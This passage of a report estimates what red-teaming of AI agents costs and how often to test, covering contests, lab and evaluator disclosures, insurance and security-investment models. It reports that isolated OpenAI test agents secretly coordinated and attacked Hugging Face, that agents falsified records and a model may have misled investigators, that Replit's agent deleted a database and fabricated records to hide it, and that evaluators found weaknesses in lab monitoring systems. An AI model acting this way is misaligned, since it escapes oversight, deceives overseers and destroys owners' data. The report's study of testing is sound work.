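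The contests have also become more frequent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI's account of testing its own model, lists six earlier rounds of Gray Swan's prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI has the strongest published automated attacker but says it will keep using human and outside testers alongside it. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that the company also planned to hire red-teaming organisations to test its defences against misuse in cyberattacks.

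Contest prize money is a poor guide to what it would cost to hire human testers. The spring 2025 contest paid an average of about $86 per participant, and each participant made about 900 attempts. If each attempt took one minute, the average contestant earned less than $6 an hour, and contestants worked about 30,000 hours in total. At $100 an hour, that work would have cost $3 million, far more than the sponsors paid in prizes. Some contestants may have used scripts, in which case they worked fewer hours and earned more per hour.

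Skilled human attackers may become harder to find. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did. The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Gray Swan's community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson says it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people involved. He has a commercial reason to present skilled attackers as scarce, since his company supplies them.

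Gray Swan has responded by training people. Its new platform offers certificates and exercises for beginners, and the company invites the best contestants to work on tests for clients. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. If he is right, higher pay would attract newcomers fairly quickly, and any shortage would be mainly among the most skilled testers.

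Companies do not seem to be planning a large increase in hiring. In Cobalt's survey, 60% of respondents said they needed stronger testing of language models, but only 42% planned to increase human-led red-teaming. The jobs are also likely to change. Help Net Security expects triage to replace setting up attacks as the valuable skill, which would favour people who know the business as well as the technology. Gray Swan's contest already combines human and automated work. Its rules require a human participant to oversee each AI agent, and the company bans anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

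## What labs, evaluators and deployers report spending

No leading lab appears to have published an annual budget for automated red-teaming. Labs and evaluators have released other figures, such as hours worked, prizes paid and investments planned, which are easy to mistake for budgets.

The shop could truthfully report several different figures for the same test. Suppose it estimates that a full test of its refund agent will cost $500, but the tokens come to $630 at list prices. With a 20% discount, the shop pays $504. If the supplier covers the whole bill with free credits, the shop pays nothing. The shop could also report the eight hours an employee spends on the results, which have no price until someone chooses an hourly rate.

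### What the labs disclose

| Lab | Figure | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training GPT-Red took as much computing as some of its largest post-training runs | Computing, with no price |
| OpenAI | More than 9,000 hours by over 400 outside testers, for GPT-5 | Hours |
| Anthropic | $55,000 in prizes for a public test of one safeguard | Money spent |
| Anthropic | At least $1 billion over five years for outside evaluation | Planned investment |
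| Google DeepMind | Less than $10 to create one strong attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash | Cost of one attack |
| Microsoft | More than 80 red-teaming operations on over 100 products | Count |
| Meta | One of four sponsors of a contest with $300,000 in prizes | Prizes offered |

The 9,000 hours come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model in August 2025. At $100 an hour, the rate assumed for experts in earlier sections, that work would cost $900,000. The testers averaged about 22 hours each and looked at several kinds of risk, so only part of the time went into attacks on agents. GPT-5 is also several releases old.

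GPT-Red probably cost OpenAI far more than those testers did, because training runs of that size are expensive. OpenAI's comparison shows that automated red-teaming has become a serious use of its computing power, but nobody outside the company can calculate the dollar cost from it.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past a filter that stops its chatbot from helping with chemical weapons. It paid four participants a total of $55,000, which is unusual because the figure is money actually spent. Anthropic estimated that the 339 participants spent 3,700 hours on the challenge, so the prizes work out to about $15 an hour, far less than hired experts would cost. The chatbot also had no tools, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of attacking an agent.

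Microsoft's red team published figures in January 2025 on how widely it works. They don't include how much work each product takes, so an operation could last two days or two months.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, announced in March 2026, is evidence that the company considers automated testing worth owning. OpenAI didn't disclose the price, which would be a poor guide to its annual spending on testing because it covered Promptfoo's staff, software and customers.

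Academic researchers are often more open about costs than the labs. The papers on AutoRISE and COPEX give API bills to the cent, and DTap's developers reported their hours and API credits. Labs have more to lose from publishing such details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing among the commercially sensitive information that the company can't share publicly.

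### A billion dollars for embedded evaluators

The largest figure linked to red-teaming comes from a deal between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic with access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work.

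Each company's planned share averages at least $200 million a year, but red-teaming is only part of the work it would fund. The evaluators will also assess whether models have the right aims, test safeguards, monitor models during training and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic gives no breakdown. If Anthropic's share were $200 million a year, red-teaming would receive $10 million at 5% of the total, or $100 million at half. Automated attacks on agents would receive only part of that amount.

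Adding the two companies' shares to get $2 billion could also count some work twice. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. If Anthropic pays Accenture for an evaluator's time and Accenture counts that evaluator's salary toward its own investment, the same work appears in both shares. The companies may have arranged their accounts to avoid this, but this isn't clear from the announcement.

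The payments also create a conflict of interest. Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, and it will now evaluate the company that pays it. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, saying it would prefer pooled or government funding but is paying directly because neither exists yet. It has set a target of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

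### METR's donors and free tokens

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, relies mainly on donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading labs. But the companies give it what it calls "significant free tokens", so its accounts leave out a large part of what its tests cost.

In November 2025, METR (2025) told donors that its three main workstreams (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) could each use about $5 million in 2026, or roughly $15 million in total. In August 2026, it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. This money may be spread over several years, and METR will also use it to study AI research speed, investigate incidents and evaluate monitoring systems.

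Two of METR's projects in 2026 were much closer to red-teaming. In March, it reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

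| Exercise | People | Hours, at 40 a week | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring | 1 | 120 | $12,000 |
| OpenAI's monitoring | 2 | 240 | $24,000 |

The hours and costs are estimates that assume full-time work. They exclude tokens and the time the labs' own staff spent helping, and people with these skills may well earn more than $100 an hour. Even at $300 an hour, the two exercises together would cost $108,000, a modest price for finding weaknesses in the systems meant to catch misbehaving agents at two of the largest labs.

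Each exercise was a single inspection, though. The formula for yearly cost in an earlier section applies to people as well as software. Repeating the two-person exercise for each of about eight major models a year would take OpenAI 1,920 hours, or $192,000 at the same rate, and would occupy both people for 24 weeks.

Embedded evaluators can work closer to that pace. By October 2026, Anthropic had given six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Six people working full time provide 240 hours a week, as many as the whole OpenAI exercise took. At $100 an hour, that is about $1.25 million a year. The six assess risks across the company, so red-teaming will probably take up only some of those hours.

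### Why one investigation used $400,000 of tokens

METR has also given much larger figures of about $400,000 in API credits for six days of work and more than $10 million for a rigorous two-month study. The six days were spent investigating something that had already gone wrong, so the $400,000 is not the price of red-teaming, though both figures could easily be mistaken for it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running hacking tests on agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and some 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Italian technology company noze's account, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000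 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 long records of what individual agents had thought and done.

Three people working eight hours a day for six days put in 144 hours, which would cost $14,400 at $100 an hour. The API credits were worth about 28 times as much. In the earlier example of weekly tests on the refund agent, people's time cost several times more than the tokens. The opposite was true in the investigation because AI agents did most of the reading. The 144 hours cover only the days on site, and writing the report would have taken more time.

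The investigators spent at most about $308 in credits on analysing each of the 1,300 records. This assumes that they spent none on the messages, which they also had to study. An ordinary probe costs about 6,000 times less, at Netguru's figure of five cents, but a simple program cannot be used to determine why hundreds of agents attacked an outside company.

The findings remained uncertain despite the higher spending. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the records they evaluated. More human reading or a second model would have made the findings more reliable, but would have cost more.

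The two-month estimate is at least 25 times the six-day figure, or about 2.5 times as much per day. It is a forecast for a serious investigation, so it is a poor benchmark for routine tests. A company that runs many agents might still set aside money for an investigation, because a red team's budget won't cover one.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work. It also generally relies on free tokens, so the $400,000 is probably the commercial value of donated credits rather than money METR spent.

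### How free credits hide the bill

Donated credits can be hard to track, as a theft at METR shows. In March 2026, a METR researcher accidentally exposed an API key, the password that lets software use a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that attackers used the key for three weeks. They used credits with a commercial value of $600,000, which a model developer had supplied free.

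The thieves used credits worth almost $29,000 a day, enough for 45 of Netguru's full runs, and METR didn't notice. METR said publicly that because it wasn't paying, there was "no natural token spend ceiling", according to the technology news site The Stack. METR's staff were also used to strange error messages from running large evaluations and having early access to models, so warnings about heavy use didn't stand out.

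A paying customer would probably have received an alarming bill or hit a spending limit. Evaluators with free tokens can get the same protection by setting their own limits and recording what each test would have cost at list price. Donors could also use those records to see how much an evaluation would cost if the labs stopped giving tokens away. This matters because an evaluator may have to criticise the labs that supply its tokens.

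The developer's real cost was probably less than $600,000. A lab that gives away tokens may lose some sales, but it pays only for the chips and electricity needed to produce them. For the same reason, a lab that attacks its own model a million times pays less than an outside customer would for the same test.

### Government institutes

Funding figures are also public for two government bodies that test leading models. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year. For fiscal year 2024, the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025. Both figures predate a large increase in political interest in AI.

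Both budgets cover far more than attacks on agents. The UK institute also studies whether models could help someone build a biological weapon, funds outside research and advises the government. CAISI writes guidelines and works on standards. Its hijacking experiment with AgentDojo took several days of staff time to prepare, which would account for very little of a $10 million budget.

The UK institute has also donated to METR and helped sponsor Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, so adding up the budgets of the institute, METR and Gray Swan's contests would count some money more than once.

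### What deployers can buy

Deployers have published even less about their spending than the labs. The best available evidence is what testing companies charge, together with an estimate from the research firm Forrester. The right-hand column shows what the shop would pay to test its refund agent every week for a year:

| Offer | Published price | Weekly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo, free version | Up to 10,000 probes a month | No fee, but the shop pays for its model |
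| Enkrypt, cheaper plan | $149 a month | $1,788, if the plan allows enough tests |
| Enkrypt, dearer plan | $1,499 a month | $17,988, on the same condition |
| HiltLock | $500 a run | $26,000 |
| Forrester's estimate | $25,000 for basic automated testing, rising to about $200,000 | Depends on how many tests the price includes |

Promptfoo's free allowance covers three of Netguru's reduced runs a month, or 7,650 probes. Running them weekly would average about 11,000 probes a month, slightly over the limit. A single full run, at 12,600 probes, would also exceed it. The shop would still have to pay for its agent's tokens, which Netguru's assumptions put at about $127 per reduced run.

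HiltLock's $500 looks slightly cheaper than the $630 that Netguru estimates for a full run, but the two may cover very different work. A run could consist of 200 probes or 20,000, and it might include a person's review of the results or only an automatic report. To compare the prices, the shop would need to know how many probes a run contains, how many times the attacker can revise each attack, and who pays for the target's tokens.

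The lower end of Forrester's range would pay for 50 HiltLock runs or nearly 14 years of Enkrypt's cheaper plan. Larger packages presumably include more human work, such as designing attacks for one company's agent. Spending $200,000 would be hard to justify for a shop whose agent can issue refunds of up to $50, but it might seem cheap to a bank whose agent can move customers' savings.

List prices also differ from what customers pay. Large buyers negotiate discounts, and sellers may offer a low price on the first contract to win later business. Some customers subscribe and then hardly use the service. The shop can use a list price to estimate what it might pay next month, but not to work out how much testing other shops do.

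Nobody seems to have surveyed deployers about what they spend on red-teaming agents. Cobalt's survey comes closest, but it asked about plans to increase human-led red-teaming, and an increase could mean going from one day a year to two. Immobiliare.it's figure of two hours of engineering time is more concrete, but it comes from one customer and doesn't include reviewing failures.

Many companies that sell agents don't even disclose whether they test them. The AI Agent Index, a survey by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, examined the public documents of 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. For 25 agents, the developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 they gave no information about testing by outsiders. Only four agents had their own system card. Some of these developers may test thoroughly without publishing the results, but customers can't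 tell which ones do.

Results for the underlying model don't fill this gap, and testing the whole agent costs more. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October 2026 that testing a whole agent remains expensive, according to EconoTimes.

### Why the figures don't add up to a budget

Anthropic's planned billion, METR's $71 million and the institutes' budgets cannot be added into a meaningful total for spending on AI testing. Anthropic's figure covers five years, METR's consists of pledges donors made over six months, and the institutes' figures are for single years. Each also includes a different mix of work.

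The largest costs may be missing, so removing the overlaps wouldn't solve the problem. No published figure covers the salaries of OpenAI's own red team, the computing for GPT-Red, or the days that engineers at thousands of deployers spend repairing their agents. Much of this work has no separate line in any company's accounts. When an engineer rewrites the refund agent's prompt after a failed test, the shop could record the time as security, product development or customer service.

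Cost per probe is also misleading. Suppose one red team spends $100,000 on two million simple probes and another spends the same on 20,000 long attacks on a coding agent. The first pays five cents a probe and the second pays $5, but the second may learn more. A team could also look efficient by sending millions of rewordings of one attack, which would lower its cost per probe.

Spending more on testing doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. A company with a badly designed agent might need a large testing budget, while a competitor that removed the dangerous tools from its agent might need very little. Publishing only total spending could therefore make the company with the worse design look safer.

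### What a useful disclosure would contain

A good disclosure would list the kinds of cost separately and say how much testing they paid for. For the shop, an invented annual statement might look like this:

| Item | Amount | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for 52 full runs (655,200 probes) | $32,760 | Money spent |
| An outside expert, one day a month | $9,600 | Money spent |
| Triage, with similar reports grouped | 433 hours | Hours |
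| Three rounds of repairs | 240 hours | Hours |

At $100 an hour, the staff time is worth $67,300 and the whole programme costs about $110,000. If the shop published only its token bill, it would leave out 70% of the cost. Reporting staff time in hours lets readers apply the wage they think is realistic. Any free credits should have their own line, valued at list price.

The statement should also give the number of releases the shop made and the number it tested, since 52 runs are much less impressive for 300 releases than for 52. It should include the agent's version and configuration, the attack success rate and the number of attempts. A software company with 500 customers should say how many of their configurations it tested directly.

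A company that reports its spending should list separately the tests it skipped because of their cost. Google DeepMind's researchers reported the tests they skipped for this reason, as did Damianakis and Psounis. Readers can use such a list to see where a larger budget would buy new information, which they can't learn from total spending.

Labs have some good reasons to withhold details, but not to withhold everything. A list of untested tools would help attackers, and exact computing figures could show competitors how a lab trains its models. A lab could still publish its staff hours and a broad range for its computing costs, such as $10 million to $30 million, without naming any weaknesses.

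Embedded evaluators could check such figures without publishing the accounts behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how this might work. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

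The same arrangement would work for testing budgets. An evaluator could confirm that a lab's published range was correct, say whether the lab had cut its testing since the previous model, and list any costs the lab refused to disclose. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, so it matters who pays for the evaluation. An evaluator that depends on the lab for its income, or for hundreds of thousands of dollars in free tokens, should disclose that support next to its findings.

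## How much testing is worth paying for

A test is worth its price if it prevents more loss than it costs. For the shop, that depends on how often its refund agent develops new weaknesses and how much each one costs before anyone notices it. Suppose each test costs c, new weaknesses arrive at a rate of λ per month, and each costs the shop L per month until a test finds it. If the shop tests every T months, a new weakness waits T/2 months on average, so the total is:

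**monthly cost = c/T + λLT/2**

Testing less often lowers the first part and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at:

**T = √(2c / (λL))**

In an invented example, a thorough test costs $5,000, a new weakness appears every two months on average (λ = 0.5 per month), and each weakness costs $20,000 a month until it is found. The best interval between tests is then one month. At that interval, the company spends $5,000 a month on tests and loses an average of another $5,000 a month to weaknesses it hasn't found yet.

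If automation cuts the cost of a test to $50, the best interval falls to about three days. The shop tests ten times as often but spends only $500 a month on tests, and its monthly losses also fall to $500. In this model, cheaper tests always lower the testing bill. If a company's testing bill rises as tests get cheaper, either its risks have grown or it is buying tests it doesn't need.

The cost of a test has to include the staff time it creates, which changes the answer for Netguru's full run:

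| Costs included | Cost per test | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $630 | 11 days |
| Tokens and triage, with similar reports grouped | $1,460 | 16 days |
| Tokens and triage of every report | $4,830 | 30 days |

### Testing every release or only some

If one release in eight brings a new weakness, λ rises in proportion to the number of releases. The best spending on tests is √(cλL/2), so it grows only with the square root. At $5,000 a test:

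| Releases per month | New weaknesses per month | Best spending on tests | Cost of testing every release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| 16 | 2 | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| 64 | 8 | $20,000 | $320,000 |

The cheaper plan accepts more harm. At 64 releases a month, undiscovered weaknesses cost the shop another $20,000.

Testing every release is worth paying for if a test costs less than the loss the shop expects from leaving a release untested until the next one. With four releases a month, that loss is 1/8 × $20,000 × 1/4 = $625. Netguru's run costs almost exactly that much, at $630, and the cost of triage brings the total well above it.

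The limit also depends on how likely the change is to introduce a weakness. A new model with a 50% chance of introducing one justifies a test costing up to $2,500, while an edit with a 1% chance justifies only $50.

### What frequent tests can't fix

So far, the model assumes that the next test finds every weakness. If each test has a 50% chance of finding a given weakness, and misses are random, the average wait triples to 3T/2. The shop should then run its $5,000 test every 18 days instead of every month.

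More frequent runs do nothing about weaknesses the suite can't find at all. Suppose the suite can find 80% of weaknesses, and the rest last six months, until a complaint or an incident reveals them. They cost the shop $12,000 a month however often it runs the suite:

**0.2 × 0.5 × $20,000 × 6 = $12,000**

Repairs take time too. At the 36-day average in Cobalt's data, weaknesses that the suite has already found cost about $9,500 a month while they wait for a fix. The $50 tests and the wait for discovery together cost less than $900, so the total is about $22,400 a month. The shop could reduce it in several ways:

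| Improvement | Monthly saving, before the cost of the improvement |
|---|---|
| Make tests free and continuous | $900 |
| Halve the repair time | $4,700 |
| Add attacks so that the suite can find 90% of weaknesses | $4,800 |
| Halve the damage that each weakness can do | $11,000 |

In this example, other measures are a better use of the next dollar than more runs. Hiring an expert for one day a month at $800 pays for itself if it adds about two percentage points to the share of weaknesses the suite can find. Lowering the refund limit may cost almost nothing. Having people approve large refunds instead would cost about $10,000 a month, and halving the damage this way would save barely more than that. These priorities would change if repairs were fast or the suite had few gaps.

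Prasad Tharippala, a security chief at the vendor Versa, gives similar advice in an interview by Zorz (2026), *What 90 days and a small budget can buy*. He would first inventory the agents, then limit the damage each can do, then set up ongoing testing.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when repeated testing and repair eventually fix everything. They assume a fixed list of N possible attacks, each with at least a probability ε of discovery in every round while it still works. Repairs must succeed, and later updates must not undo them. The number of rounds that gives a probability of at least 1 − δ of fixing the whole list is:

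**rounds = ln(N/δ) / ε**

If each of 100 attacks has a 5% chance of being discovered per round, it takes about 150 rounds, or three years of weekly tests, to be 95% confident of finding and fixing them all. If half of the repairs fail, it takes twice as long. If the suite has no chance of finding one of the attacks, no number of rounds can provide that confidence.

Repairs that fix more attacks at once can help more than extra rounds of testing. Suppose each round tries one of 100 attacks at random. Fixing all of them takes 519 rounds on average if each repair fixes only the attack just tried, but 29 if the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair fixes a whole family.

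For an agent that changes often, the hardest assumption to meet is that repairs last, because a new model can undo them. New tools and longer conversations also add to the list of possible attacks. Majumdar and Chavan show that a company can eventually block each attack on a growing list and still have at least one open at all times.

### Attackers who choose when to strike

In the inspection model, harm arrives at a steady rate, but an attacker who knows that the shop tests on the first of the month can strike the next day and use a weakness for the whole interval. The average wait from attack to test then doubles, and the best interval for the $5,000 test falls from a month to about three weeks.

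Attackers also decide whether to attack at all. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a game in which the defender first pays for a rate of discovery, m, and a rate of repair after a break-in, μ. The attacker sees both and decides how much effort to make. Attacking isn't worthwhile if:

**m × μ ≥ v × r / c**

Here v is the attacker's gain per unit of time, r is how quickly effort turns into a usable attack, and c is the attacker's cost per unit of effort. If AI makes attacks ten times cheaper, the defender has to raise m × μ tenfold to keep deterring the attacker, for example by making both discovery and repair about 3.2 times faster.

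In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, extra spending helped attackers more than defenders, because in incident investigations the strongest models came close to their best scores within about 20 tool calls.

In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, a defender who could pay only for discovery faced a 58% chance of a break-in and an average of 0.58 time units of compromise per opportunity. Paying for faster repair as well left the chance at 58% but cut the average to 0.25. The parameters are illustrative, so the example supports considering repair but doesn't establish how much to spend on it.

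The game also adds discoveries by software and people into a single rate, and its solution is to use whichever is cheaper. That is poor advice if each finds weaknesses that the other misses, as Majumdar and Chavan recognise elsewhere in the paper.

### Rare, very large losses

Suppose one weakness in 1,000 costs the shop $20 million. This adds $20,000 to the average loss per weakness. But at six new weaknesses a year, the shop has only about a 6% chance of encountering such a weakness in a decade, so its own records would probably not include its most expensive risk.

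Averages are also misleading when a single loss could close the business. A shop might reasonably pay more than the average loss of $20,000 to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $20 million. If the whole loss happens at once, as when someone steals the customer database, a test the next day is too late to reduce it. The shop has to test before the release or keep the agent away from that data.

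### A ceiling on security spending

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed the best-known model of security investment in 2002. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains how it works. A company faces a probability v of a breach that would cost L in total, so its expected loss is vL. If it spends z on security, the probability falls to S(z). The company chooses z to maximise:

**net benefit = [v − S(z)] × L − z**

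Say the shop expects to lose $100,000 a year, and the first $10,000 of extra spending halves the probability of a breach. If S(z) = v / (1 + z/$10,000), the best extra budget is about $21,600, which leaves an expected loss of about $31,600. Each dollar beyond that would prevent less than a dollar of loss. If the first halving cost $100,000 or more, the best extra budget would be zero.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of such curves, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For the shop, that limit is $36,800. The best budget can also fall as vulnerability rises, because a very weak system may be too expensive to improve.

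The 37% rule depends on the shape of S, the curve of remaining risk against spending. According to *SECAdvisor* (2023), the rule holds if S is log-convex, meaning that each further dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk as the one before, or a smaller share. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs curves that meet Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but for which it is worth spending up to half of the expected loss. Dropping one smoothness condition raises that figure to close to 100%.

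Willemson's curves describe threats that a company can remove almost completely for a fixed sum, which is often possible with agents. If $60,000 of engineering work would replace a dangerous tool and eliminate the shop's $100,000 expected loss, the shop should pay for it, even though the price exceeds the limit set by the 37% rule.

The 37% rule is even less reliable when attackers act strategically. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the Gordon–Loeb model often recommends too little spending, and that a rational defender may spend up to the full potential loss. The rule is therefore best used as a warning threshold for routine testing budgets, and a company that wants to exceed it should be able to explain why its case is different.

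### Losses that fall on other people

If the shop bears only a quarter of the harm its agent causes, its best schedule under the inspection model is to test half as often as it should. Customers whose addresses leak bear much of the rest. An extension of the Gordon–Loeb model raises the spending ceiling to 37% of the combined expected loss of the shop and outsiders. If the shop's expected loss is $100,000 and outsiders' is $50,000, the ceiling rises from $36,800 to $55,200, but the shop has little reason to spend the difference.

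Shared weaknesses create a similar problem for the software company with 500 shops. Suppose one flaw costs each shop $400 a month. A single shop would run a $5,000 test about every seven months. A company that counted the losses of all 500 would test about every ten days, at a monthly cost of $32 per shop. The company has a reason to test that often only if its contracts, its reputation or the law make it bear those losses.

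Making the software company fully liable for losses may not be the best solution. *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) studies a market in which both the software company and its customers can invest in security. Under full liability, the company spends too little on deterring attacks and too much on controlling damage. Lam finds that a minimum standard combined with partial liability can produce the right investment. For agents, this could mean requiring the company to test the shared product while each customer remains responsible for part of the loss from its own settings.

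### How little is known about losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) contains the most useful collection of evidence on losses. AIUC, which led the report, sells insurance for agents and so benefits when companies worry about these risks, but the report openly describes the data as poor. Insurers have not pooled their claims data, many lawsuits end in private settlements, and an agent can keep producing plausible but wrong results without anyone noticing. The EU requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, though much of that information will reach only regulators.

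The available figures point in different directions. AIUC's index of public AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while its index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and the worst incidents seem to be getting more expensive:

- In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline later had to honour it.
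- In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google, alleging that false claims in an AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.
- Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a freeze on changes, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the loss.

Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. The shop can't turn this into a value for λ or L, because the figure doesn't show how many clients had losses, how large the losses were or whether agents caused them.

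The shop can estimate λ only roughly from its own tests. If it finds six new weaknesses in a year, the estimate is 0.5 a month, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.18 and 1.1. Weaknesses that the suite can't find would raise the true rate further.

The best interval is not very sensitive to such errors. If the shop tests monthly because it believes λ is 0.5, its total cost is at most about 13% above the minimum, wherever the true λ falls in that range.

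The monthly loss, L, is much harder to estimate. With refunds capped at $50, a loss of $20,000 a month means at least 400 wrongful refunds. If the true figure is $500 a month, the shop should run its $5,000 test about every six months. A bank that could lose $2 million a month should run the same test every three days. If the estimate of L is off by a factor of 100, the interval is off by a factor of ten and the total cost is about five times the minimum.

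*Profit is the Red Team* (2026) proposes that red teams measure how much money an attack steals as well as whether it works, which can improve the estimate. The shop could tell its automated attacker to extract as much money as possible from the fake ledger. That would show how much an attacker could steal, but the shop would still have to guess how often anyone would try.

### What insurers and regulators require

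An insurer can make the shop care about losses it would otherwise ignore, but it can also weaken the shop's reason to test. If a policy covered every loss in full at a fixed price, L would be zero for the shop, which would have no financial reason to test. The insurer therefore has to require tests or offer lower prices to customers who run them.

The quarterly tests in AIUC's standard are the clearest testing interval linked to insurance, and Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's prices reflect how safe the agent is. Trout and colleagues propose that other insurers require regular red-teaming and use the results to set prices, but most exposure to agents still falls under ordinary policies that don't mention AI.

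Insurance discounts can change behaviour. Malpractice insurers in the US cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted recommended safety practices, and these practices probably contributed to a large fall in deaths. If the shop paid $20,000 a year for insurance, a 20% discount would save it $4,000. That would buy the tokens for six of Netguru's full runs, but it wouldn't cover even one run if a person had to review every report.

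Many insurers are leaving the market. Since January 2026, standard US forms have let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Specialist insurers offer up to $50 million of explicit AI cover, often for a narrow set of risks. A shop without cover bears its own losses in full, which gives it more reason to test, but it may be unable to compensate customers after a large loss.

Regulators seem to have set few testing intervals for companies that deploy agents. The existing proposals are more general:

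- Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Fintech & Financial services* recommends a review of the likely effects of every modification, and ranking systems partly by how often their components change.
- CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* wants governments to license independent organisations that verify AI systems, and to prepare public support for catastrophic losses that hit many companies at once.

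Such losses are a serious problem for insurers because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that policies exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model. Under such a policy, the shop would pay for the damage if its supplier's next update made the agent easier to fool, so even an insured shop would still need to test after that update.
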